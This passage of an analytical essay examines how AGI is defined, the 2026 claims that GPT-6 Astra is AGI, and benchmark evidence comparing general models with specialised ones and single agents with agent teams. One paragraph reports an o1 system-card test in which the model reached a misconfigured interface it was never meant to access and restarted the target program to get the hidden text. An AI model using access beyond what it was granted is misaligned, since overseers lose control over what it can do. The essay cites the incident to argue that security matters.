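Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, raise a more practical objection in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, because people sometimes call for a "Manhattan Project" to build it. The bomb was a clear goal because an explosion left no doubt that the project had succeeded, and its use changed the world at once. They expect AGI to have neither property. If a company announced that it had built AGI, businesses, governments and safety researchers would have no particular reason to act differently the next day.

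They think better definitions cannot solve this. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but anyone who wants to recognise it when it arrives has to define it by the system's properties, which are only loosely connected to those effects.

- Definitions by effect, such as the Charter's, describe the world as much as the machine. An AI cannot outperform medical researchers if society rightly refuses to let it run large experiments on patients, however capable it is.
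- Definitions by internal workings, such as whether the system really understands causes, are very hard to check from outside.
- Definitions by behaviour usually rely on benchmarks, and developers can improve the scores without making the system more useful.

Their economic argument is that new technologies take decades to spread. They also distinguish capability, which belongs to a system, from power, which people give it by letting it act. On this view, no level of capability by itself makes AI uncontrollable, because people can keep it under supervision.

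That distinction is useful but less sharp than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model describes a hacking test in which the model had to retrieve hidden text from another program, but that program was broken. The model reached a misconfigured interface, failed to repair the program, and then started a new copy with a command that printed the text. Nobody had meant to give it that access. A more capable system may find more of these gaps, so its power would depend partly on its capability. People can respond by tightening security, but they need to know how capable the system is to judge how much security it requires.

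Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI would lead to unlimited acceleration, but they concede that they could be wrong and want early-warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI do not capture this ability, since a system could be an AGI without being close to self-improvement, or the reverse. This mismatch is a good reason to stop waiting for an announcement of AGI, but their concession also means that some thresholds in AI development could be worth acting on.

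### Six traps for researchers

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* is about choosing research goals. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list six traps and say they think that talk of AGI makes these traps worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People share a word and assume they share a goal | News stories that repeat claims about AGI without a definition |
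| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute | Describing a model's ability to link objects with their context as "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat choices about values as purely technical | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence |
| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives decide the goal, whatever its merits | Chasing the top score on a popular benchmark |
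| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off hard decisions | Papers that praise generality without defining it |
| Normalised exclusion | Those who set the goals leave out affected people and other disciplines | Claims that AI will replace experts, made without consulting them |

They recommend that researchers set specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and involve more people in choosing them. If a hospital project aims to reduce missed fractures by a fifth, for instance, people can see whether it has failed, and radiologists can say whether the aim is sensible, neither of which is possible when the goal is "progress towards AGI".

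Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher, told Scientific American that the term "AGI" also worked as a pejorative. It implied that everyone outside the AGI community was wasting time on limited problems, although work on some of those problems, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped the whole field.

Most of the traps are not specific to AGI. Researchers chased benchmark scores and ignored outside experts before the term was popular, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that it makes these habits worse. They offer little direct evidence of how much worse. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, which is at least as vague as AGI and would produce its own illusion of consensus. They acknowledge that somebody might find an account of AGI that avoids the traps. Their case is stronger against having any single grand goal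 than against using the term "AGI", which people may still need to describe what companies are trying to build, including when they object to it.

### Driving to the Bay Area

In *The term AGI is almost useless* (2026), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She accepts that vague words can be useful, and gives love and justice as examples. In her view, AGI was useful too when all AI was narrow, because all of those ideas were far away and the term only had to give a general direction. She thinks the best systems now meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others', so the term no longer gives a clear direction.

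The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied in June 2026 by comparing reaching AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. The area's exact boundary matters only on arrival. Someone setting out from Chicago doesn't need to know whether a particular suburb counts, because the first thousand miles are the same wherever the boundary lies.

*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* made a similar comparison in January 2025: planning a holiday in New York is easy until the travellers get close and have to choose a theatre and seats. The essay infers that AGI must be close because people now argue about whether it has arrived, but that doesn't follow. A commenter pointed out that quarrels over the term "Dyson sphere", a vast structure that would capture most of a star's energy, are no reason to expect one soon. People may disagree about whether AGI has arrived because some use the word for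 something near and others for something much further off.

This is also the main limit of Irving's comparison. The towns of the Bay Area are close together, so a driver who reaches one can soon reach the others. But Toner gave up the term because AI abilities are so uneven that different definitions of AGI could be met many years apart. The comparison also assumes that all developers are on the same path. Drexler and Suleyman want them to take a different one, and the vague term "AGI" does not help anyone choose between the two paths.

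Toner would prefer that people name the change they expect and what would trigger it. Her examples include AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as people, and AI that no longer needs people for energy or chips. She would use "superintelligence" for the general idea of AI far beyond today's systems. She considers the term as fuzzy as "AGI", but still useful because superintelligence is still far enough away. One reader replied that misleading definitions of "superintelligence" were already appearing.

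How precise a term needs to be depends on what people use it for. "AGI" was precise enough for Goertzel to distinguish his research from work on chess programs, but it is too vague for a hospital that wants to know whether a system can run a ward overnight, or for a government that wants warning before AI research runs without people.

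## The view that AGI already exists

Unlike Toner, some writers still find the term "AGI" useful. They think its more lenient definitions are the right ones and conclude that AGI already exists. Philosophers and computer scientists argued for this view well before OpenAI's president adopted it in September 2026.

### Generality without much skill

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that chatbots such as ChatGPT had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They conceded that these models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but engineers could program it, unlike its predecessors, for many kinds of calculation.

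They listed five ways in which language models were general: the topics they covered, the tasks they could do, the kinds of input they could handle (such as images and sound), the languages they could use, and their ability to follow new instructions. The argument depends mostly on the last of these. A user can invent a word puzzle and explain it in a sentence, and the model will attempt it, even though no engineer planned for it.

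*AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) found that Agüera y Arcas still believed AGI already exists. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can take on an open-ended range of other tasks.

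*Levels of AGI* (2023) also classed ChatGPT as general, but one level below AGI in the usual sense. The disagreement was therefore about how capable a general system must be to count as AGI.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also limited their claim to "information tasks" that people can pose and answer in words and that have measurable results. This includes translating a letter or sitting an exam, but excludes much of a nurse's or site manager's daily work.

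They thought people resisted their conclusion because they distrusted the tests, favoured a rival theory of intelligence, wanted humans to be special, or feared the economic consequences. They partly sympathised with the distrust, since developers often train models on the kinds of questions that exams contain. The other three reasons concern the critics' motives, which don't show whether the critics are wrong. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) replied a week later, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, that breathless predictions about AGI were nothing new and still weren't true.

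### What we demand of machines and of each other

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a more careful case for this view in *Nature*. According to the extracts in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they began with a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. We can't look inside other people's heads, so we judge whether they understand something by what they say and which problems they solve. Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way.

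Chen and colleagues use three tiers of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. (In 2025, other researchers at San Diego found that judges in a Turing test took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time.) The second is expert work, such as gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues say that language models have reached the first two.

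They then argue that critics expect machines to do things that no individual human can do. Everyone has false memories, and nobody masters every field or solves every problem, yet we still call people intelligent. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

This is a strong reply to the most demanding definitions. Amodei's "powerful AI", for example, has to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and no person is. It's a weaker reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, whose standard is one well-educated adult. Nearly every adult can remember yesterday's shopping list, but GPT-5 scored zero for that kind of memory. A commenter on Daily Nous compared such gaps to Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder whose sufferers are still generally intelligent. The comparison seems right about intelligence, but it doesn't help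 with definitions based on work, because someone with the disorder would find it very hard to learn a new job.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The slip matters because general intelligence in the everyday sense is a fairly low bar. A four-year-old has it but couldn't hold a job. Most definitions of AGI also require a higher level of performance.

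The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the Daily Nous discussion to judging people and machines by the same evidence. Shoppers can usually recognize a real apple at a glance, but if they learned that many people had been making convincing fakes, they would need to look more closely, and it wouldn't be prejudice to do so. Engineers built language models to produce text like ours, so Maudlin thinks fluent text from them is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same text from a person. That's a good reason to test models more thoroughly than we test people, but it doesn't show that models would fail those tests.

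Chen and colleagues also respond to critics who say that children learn from few examples while models need enormous amounts of text. They argue that someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays as well as someone who took one year. That is true, but Chollet wanted to measure how quickly each of them learned, so the reply does not answer the objection for anyone who accepts his definition.

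### Brockman and Huang

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might eventually see the model as the arrival of AGI, and that he ended the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, without saying which definition he meant. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he agreed that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled.

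Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a report from the AGI Society, which runs the research field's conference, points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

Huang had already said in March that AGI was here. Fortune (2026) reported that the podcaster Lex Fridman had given him an odd test for it, which was whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. If AGI existed in March, Astra can't have brought it in September, unless Huang used the term differently each time.

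Both men's companies stand to gain from the claim. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) noted that OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the day of Huang's post. A financial interest is a good reason to compare Astra with definitions that other people wrote earlier, although it doesn't make the claim false.

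### Astra against the definitions

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. The AGI Society's report collects other results OpenAI published, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step business workflows across several applications. Based on these results and the ARC-AGI-3 scores, Astra compares with the main definitions of AGI roughly as follows.

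| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competent at most tasks that people can put into words, including new ones (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Met | They thought the models of 2023 qualified |
| As much evidence of intelligence as we accept from a person (Chen and colleagues) | Met | They thought earlier models had reached the expert tier |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Not measured | Nobody can compute the score, and it has no pass mark |
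| Learns any skill a person can, as efficiently (Chollet, ARC Prize) | Not met | 62.7% on new games with the standard harness, 99.9% with OpenAI's features; other skills not measured |
| "Competent AGI" (*Levels of AGI*) | Not measured | Superb at mathematics, but there is no agreed list of tasks |
| Ten abilities of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not measured | Their published scores stop at GPT-5, with 57 out of 100 |
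| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Not measured | No test covers most work, and physical work is missing altogether |
| Does any remote job for weeks on its own (Aschenbrenner) | Not met | 41.4% on business workflows |

The two definitions that Astra clearly meets come from people who thought earlier models already met them, so Astra adds little to their case. The conclusion that Astra falls short of Aschenbrenner's remote worker is a judgement, because AutomationBench covers only a sample of office work. But an employee who failed more than half of its tasks would not be ready to work alone for weeks.

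The AGI Society says there is no generally accepted test for AGI, and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. For Turing's imitation game, it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. It also warns against crediting Astra with the proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI announced days after the launch. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and OpenAI used Astra only to formalise and check it.

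### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games with two different harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, and with it Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The second harness, the "Provider Adapter", used features that OpenAI had designed for its own model. It preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations, so the model could build on earlier work.

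With the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% on the "low" reasoning setting to 62.7% on the highest. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% on every setting, even with the extra reasoning switched off. Memory therefore mattered more than extra reasoning in these games, which suggests that Astra could work them out but, without the adapter, was losing track of what it had worked out. The comparison comes close to a direct test of whether memory is a bottleneck, because the model stayed the same while its access to its own earlier reasoning improved.

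With the adapter and the highest setting, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. The comparison group was about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles.

ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra did not. That condition is arguably harsh, since human players don't have to forget everything between moves except their own notes. ARC Prize doesn't claim that the higher score makes Astra AGI either. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that even a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world.

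### Learning that lasts, work without supervision, and bodies

The memory that helped Astra lasts for only one game, so the test doesn't show whether the model could learn a firm's filing system on Monday and still know it on Friday. A harness can save notes between jobs, but Hendrycks and colleagues would probably give no points for that. Nobody seems to have published a score for Astra on durable learning, which is the most important gap in the table.

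There is more evidence about reliability, but it is hard to interpret. If Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench is the share of workflows it finishes correctly, it fails about six in ten, and a supervisor has to check all ten to find the failures. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's internal tests gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. (A hallucination is a confident statement that the model has made up.) Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured a fall from 92% to 51%. Both found a large improvement, but an employer would supervise a worker with a 4% rate very differently from one with a 51% rate, and the rate in a particular job depends on the questions it involves.

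Astra also ranked much lower against competitors than its predecessor did on Artificial Analysis's version of a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. This weakens the case that Astra meets the Charter's definition.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticised OpenAI for changing its published figures after the launch. The hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2.0%, then back to 4.2%. They blamed "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test with small changes until the score looks as good as possible. The ARC-AGI-3 score also rose, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9% on the website. Both scores appear in ARC Prize's results for different reasoning settings, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the highest-scoring one. The difference hardly matters when scores are this high, but on a test with lower scores, reporting only the best setting could make a model look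 much more reliable than it is.

The evidence includes almost no physical work. Axios reported that Astra can lay out a printed circuit board in design software, but someone still has to solder the board. Chen and colleagues deny that intelligence needs a body, and point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. This is a fair answer to people who define AGI by thinking, but not to those who use the Charter's definition, which doesn't exclude physical work. Daniel Story, a commenter on Daily Nous, also found the argument inconsistent with Chen and colleagues' own definition, because some human cognitive tasks involve controlling movement.

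### Who moved the bar?

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute in Sydney, told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) that he was very confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. He thinks ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems, and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

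Two of the researchers who popularised the idea of AGI told Musser that today's systems don't qualify. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. Goertzel uses Astra and says that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. His first point is a strange objection, because a machine that could do everything he can do would meet most definitions of AGI, so his case rests on the missing creative spark.

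Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus responded to the *Nature* article in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as a warning against inferring intelligence from behaviour, since similar answers can come from very different processes. But people and models behaved differently in the hard cases, so the experiment is a better argument for harder tests than for no longer judging machines by their behaviour.

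People who think AGI is here often reply that critics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026), by the research firm Forrester, says the industry has been extending its definition of AGI for years. Forrester had published its own definition 13 months earlier, and judged that Astra met it at the first of four stages. Musser agrees that the field used to redraw the line between people and machines after every advance, such as the victories at chess and go, but he says AI companies are now trying to erase that line.

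Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the opposite accusation, that others have watered down the original idea of AGI. They say it required flexible competence in new situations and "autonomous goal-directed behavior", and that others later reduced it to high benchmark scores or economically useful work. The history supports only part of this. Wang and Goertzel did emphasise new situations, but in Legg and Hutter's measure the environment supplies the goal, so an agent never has to choose its own. Gubrud's 1997 definition already included a test of practical use, so the economic version is not a recent dilution.

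The charge that critics keep moving the bar is easiest to check against people who wrote their standards down in advance. ARC Prize said beforehand that a perfect score on its test would not settle whether AGI had been achieved. It has replaced the test twice as models improved and is planning the next one, but it describes the series as a way to measure the remaining gap between AI and people. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to the same list when he answered Huang. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who argue that AGI already exists, said that people should amend a test if passing it turns out not to be enough. Defenders of their view therefore can't object to every revision, though they can object when a critic revises a standard only after seeing the result.

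### Judging the definition before the machine

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes to settle some of this before anybody looks at a score. The method rates a definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- **Testability:** competent judges could agree on whether a system has passed.
- **Breadth:** the definition fixes a wide range of tasks in advance, or requires success in unfamiliar conditions.
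- **Autonomy:** it states whether a system must act on its own. Either answer will do, but silence won't.
- **Comparison:** it specifies which humans, or what other standard, the system has to match.
- **Stability:** the same rule gives comparable results over time, and nobody can change it after seeing a score.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from a positive verdict, who certifies the result and who may revise the rule. Aguilera Briones does not grade this audit or calculate a total, because a company that gains from the verdict could still control a technically good definition. The five grades are as follows.

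| Family of definition | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Does most valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Grid of levels (*Levels of AGI*) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human psychological tests (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
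| Efficient learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth position, that nobody should expect a single definition, rates low on testability and gets no other grades.

Aguilera Briones tries the method on a common argument, that AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The argument succeeds only on the first family of definitions, where the person making the claim can choose the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI with a well-educated adult, but they require a match across all ten abilities, and the systems of 2025 had large gaps. Much of the argument's appeal comes from using this demanding comparison without requiring a match across all ten abilities. A defender can reply that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is too strict. Aguilera Briones accepts this position as legitimate, provided the defender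 argues openly for the looser definition.

Some of these verdicts rest on old evidence. The argument failed on efficient learning partly because the best entry in the 2025 ARC competition solved only 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Astra has since scored far higher on the harder interactive games. The high grade for testability in that row also looks too generous now. A system has achieved a nearly perfect score, but the organisation that runs the test says this doesn't establish AGI, so competent judges still can't use the test to declare that a system has passed.

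Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, graded them and ran the trial, and acknowledges that independent graders still need to repeat it. The criteria also suit one purpose, reaching a public verdict that contracts or regulations could depend on. Someone who wanted an early warning of danger might prefer a looser definition and accept false alarms.

Under this method, nobody can judge the September 2026 claims as Brockman and Huang stated them, because they gave no definition to assess. The audit would still record that Brockman, OpenAI's president, was assessing his own company's model, that Huang's company had supplied the chips for it, and that neither man named an outside body that could reject the claims.

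## Do general systems outperform specialised ones?

We can ask whether a specialised system would do a particular job better than Astra without deciding whether Astra counts as an AGI. Supporters of a single general system expect it to outperform specialised ones, while supporters of many systems expect the specialists to do better, at least at the same cost. The results so far depend heavily on the kind of task, and many comparisons are unfair because the general model is also newer, larger or more expensive to run.

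### Mathematics olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems a year, each worth seven points, and requires complete proofs. The best AI result in 2024 came from two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, while AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A year later, language models beat the two systems' combined score.

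| Year | System | Points out of 42 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | People translated the problems into Lean first; one solution took minutes, others up to three days |
| 2025 | Language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 35 | The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 and Huawei's Celia | 42 | A time limit, no human help, and grading by the IMO's organisers |

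OpenAI's 2025 model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, like the human contestants. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the company also claimed that the model was not built for the olympiad and used only general-purpose techniques. The model was experimental, and the best models that *MathArena* (2025) tested on the same problems scored slightly less than 40%. A year later, The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reported the two perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 human contestants matched. Xiaohongshu achieved its perfect score with the lightest of the three models in its family, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

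This shows that general models caught up, but not that being general made them better. The 2026 language models had the benefit of two more years of progress than the 2024 specialists. The investor Deedy Das gave the 2026 problems to four more systems, including one from Axiom Math, a mathematics start-up, and reported that each scored 42 points, the maximum. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that agents running on Anthropic's Claude graded these answers, so the scores are less reliable than the official ones. If the scores are right, a specialist matched the general models' top score. Mathematics also suits language models unusually well, since developers can check many answers automatically and train on the results.

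The price has fallen along with the time. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) describes tests that Cline, which makes a coding agent, ran on the 2026 problems. A DeepSeek model reached the gold standard for 12 cents. Spending more didn't guarantee a better result, as GLM 5.2 cost $2.39 and scored 21 points. The small model Qwen 3.6 35B A3B cost 23 cents and scored 16 points, the same as the median human contestant. These are unofficial results from a vendor's own tests.

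### Medical models

General models have overtaken medical ones on some tests too. *LiveMedBench* (2026) grades answers to clinical cases against a list of criteria. Commercial general models such as GPT-5.2 scored highest, followed by open general models and then models trained specifically for medicine. This ranking is useful to a hospital choosing among available models, but it doesn't show whether medical training helps, because the commercial models are probably much larger than the medical ones.

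*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) compares general and medical models of the same size on questions about medical images. One pair has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and the other has 4 billion. In both pairs, the general model did better on all five types of image. The paper suggests that medical training can add knowledge but also leave a model more likely to invent things. However, part of the gap in the smaller pair may come from differences between the underlying models, because it compares Alibaba's Qwen3-VL with MedGemma, which Google built from its own Gemma model.

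A cleaner comparison is between the same model before and after medical training. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) compared Gemma 3 with MedGemma, its medically trained version, in eight specialties. At 4 billion parameters, MedGemma was better in most specialties, and its accuracy was higher by 0.241 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in kidney medicine and 0.174 in emergency medicine. At 27 billion parameters, it was better in only some specialties and had no advantage in kidney medicine.

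Other results are more favourable to specialists. *Medmarks* (2026) tested six medical models and found gains over their general counterparts on most of its datasets. In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025), MedGPT, a medical model designed with clinical safety in mind, scored well on both safety and effectiveness, while every general model was weaker on safety than on effectiveness. But *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests how well models appraise research articles, found specialists and generalists roughly level, with a significant difference in only one pair. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist image models performed poorly on rare types of scan.

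Medical training often helps a small model, but the benefit seems to shrink or become less consistent as the model grows. A frontier general model can still beat the medical models on the market, probably because it is larger. I therefore wouldn't conclude from these results that either kind of system is better overall. *Medmarks* suggests, but only as a hypothesis, that the best general models would also gain from medical training.

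MedGemma started as a general model, so even a clear win for it would not show that developers can skip general training. Belova and colleagues concede that a small model trained on excellent text from one field can gain recall and fluency but "often" still cannot reason deeply. Their practice questions are meant to teach that reasoning.

### Where specialised systems still lead

Specialised systems seem to lead in protein structure prediction, weather forecasting and chess. In a blind assessment in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published, and its median score was 92.4 out of 100. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023), trained on about four decades of weather records, beat the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute. Nobody seems to have published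 a result in which a general language model came close to either system without using a specialised tool.

Chess ratings give an idea of how large a gap can be. If one player is rated d points above another, the weaker player's expected share of the points is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

A chess player rated 800 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in a hundred games. Stockfish, a free chess program, is rated around 3,600 on computer lists. In August 2025 OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for language models, and Magnus Carlsen, who commentated on the final, guessed its strength at about 1,200. Newer models may be much stronger. If human and computer ratings are roughly comparable, a model of o3's strength would need to gain 1,600 points, making it about as good as Carlsen, to score even one point in a hundred games against Stockfish.

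These three fields share some features that most jobs lack. Each has a great deal of data in a single format and a clear score that developers can train a system to improve. Running a hospital ward, for example, has no standard input or agreed score. The data in these fields is also a poor fit for a model that mainly reads text. GraphCast starts from measurements at about a million points around the globe, which would be impractical to enter as text.

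GraphCast also fits The Bitter Lesson, since it replaced equations that people had refined for decades with learning from data, but it can only forecast the weather.

### Cheap models and routers

Tomašev and colleagues' case for routing depends on cheap models being good enough for many requests. To build a router that identifies those requests, developers can run past requests through two models, grade the answers, and train a small program to predict how likely each model is to answer a new request correctly.

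The router then has to weigh the saving against the risk of a mistake. It should choose the small model when

$$(q - p) \times e < c_L - c_S$$

Here q and p are the chances that the large and the small model get the answer right, e is the cost of a mistake, and the c terms are the prices of the two models. Suppose the large model costs 10 cents a request and the small one 1 cent, a saving of 9 cents. If a mistake costs $1 to fix, the small model is the better choice if its accuracy is less than 9 percentage points below the large model's. If a mistake costs $50, the gap must be under 0.18 points. So a shop might send most requests to the small model, while a hospital with the same two models might send it almost none.

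In a cascade, the small model always answers first and the large one takes over if the answer fails a check, so the system doesn't have to predict anything. With the same prices, passing on a fifth of the requests brings the average cost to 1 + (0.2 × 10) = 3 cents. The firm saves money as long as it passes on fewer than 90% of them. This works well for software, where a program can run tests on the answer, but the quality of medical advice can't be checked as quickly.

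*AgentBalance* (2025) builds teams of agents by choosing which language models to use before deciding how they should communicate. With the smallest token budget, it scored 71.9% on MMLU, a broad exam, against 61.8% for the better of two rival methods. With the largest budget, it scored 88.0% and a rival scored 86.8%. The mix of models seems to matter most when the token budget is small.

Building a specialised system also costs money. If training, testing and connecting it costs $180,000 and it saves 9 cents a request, it recovers that cost after two million requests. By then, a cheaper general model may be available. Belova and colleagues cite experiments in which networks made of separate modules needed far fewer examples to learn a task, which would lower the initial cost. But this happened when the modules matched the structure of the task, and for many tasks nobody knows that structure.

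### One agent or a team

Many experiments find that a team of agents beats one agent answering once. But the team also makes more calls to the model, and one agent might do just as well with the same number of calls. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) examined nine studies for this problem. In one of them, single answers were right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents who debated their answers reached 71.5%. A simple majority vote among five independent answers reached 74.7% with fewer calls, because the debate began with those same five answers and then continued.

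The nine studies included 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer and which could be repeated against a stronger baseline. In 53 of these, the team's advantage disappeared when the single model could also answer several times. On average, teams scored about 4 points lower than baselines with repeated answers or a matched budget.

Debates are expensive because every agent has to read what the others wrote. If K agents debate for T rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the number of independent answers that would use the same number of tokens is

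$$KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one call. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the question, this comes to 10 + (20 × 0.5) = 20 answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi would have experimenters record six resources: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent answers, and calls to outside tools. Two systems with equal budgets on one of these can be far apart on another.

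Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, kept thinking tokens equal and explained why a single agent might do better. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent has read and worked out, and M the messages that a team would make from C. A theorem called the data processing inequality states that

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

In words, messages made from C cannot contain more information about the answer than C itself. Summarising for a colleague can only lose information.

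Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require several facts in a row. With 1,000 thinking tokens, a single agent averaged 41.8% and the best team design 38.8%. With 10,000, they averaged 42.6% and 42.3%. The best team was well ahead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for either to reason usefully. Teams also did better than a single agent when the text was heavily damaged, for instance by replacing 70% of it with random tokens. Working in steps apparently let a team filter out some of the noise that confused a single agent.

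The inequality does not apply to teams whose members know things that the single agent does not, and these are the teams the patchwork hypothesis is about. Suppose three people each see a different coin and have to say whether the number of heads is odd. Any two of them can only guess, but all three together can answer with certainty. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi presented a mathematical version of this example and also tested an open model on a task that splits the evidence between agents. The agents did worse than random guessing among the four options, so complementary information is not enough if agents cannot combine it.

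The largest experiment, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), compared a single agent with four team designs, using nine models and six sets of tasks. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
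| Searching the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

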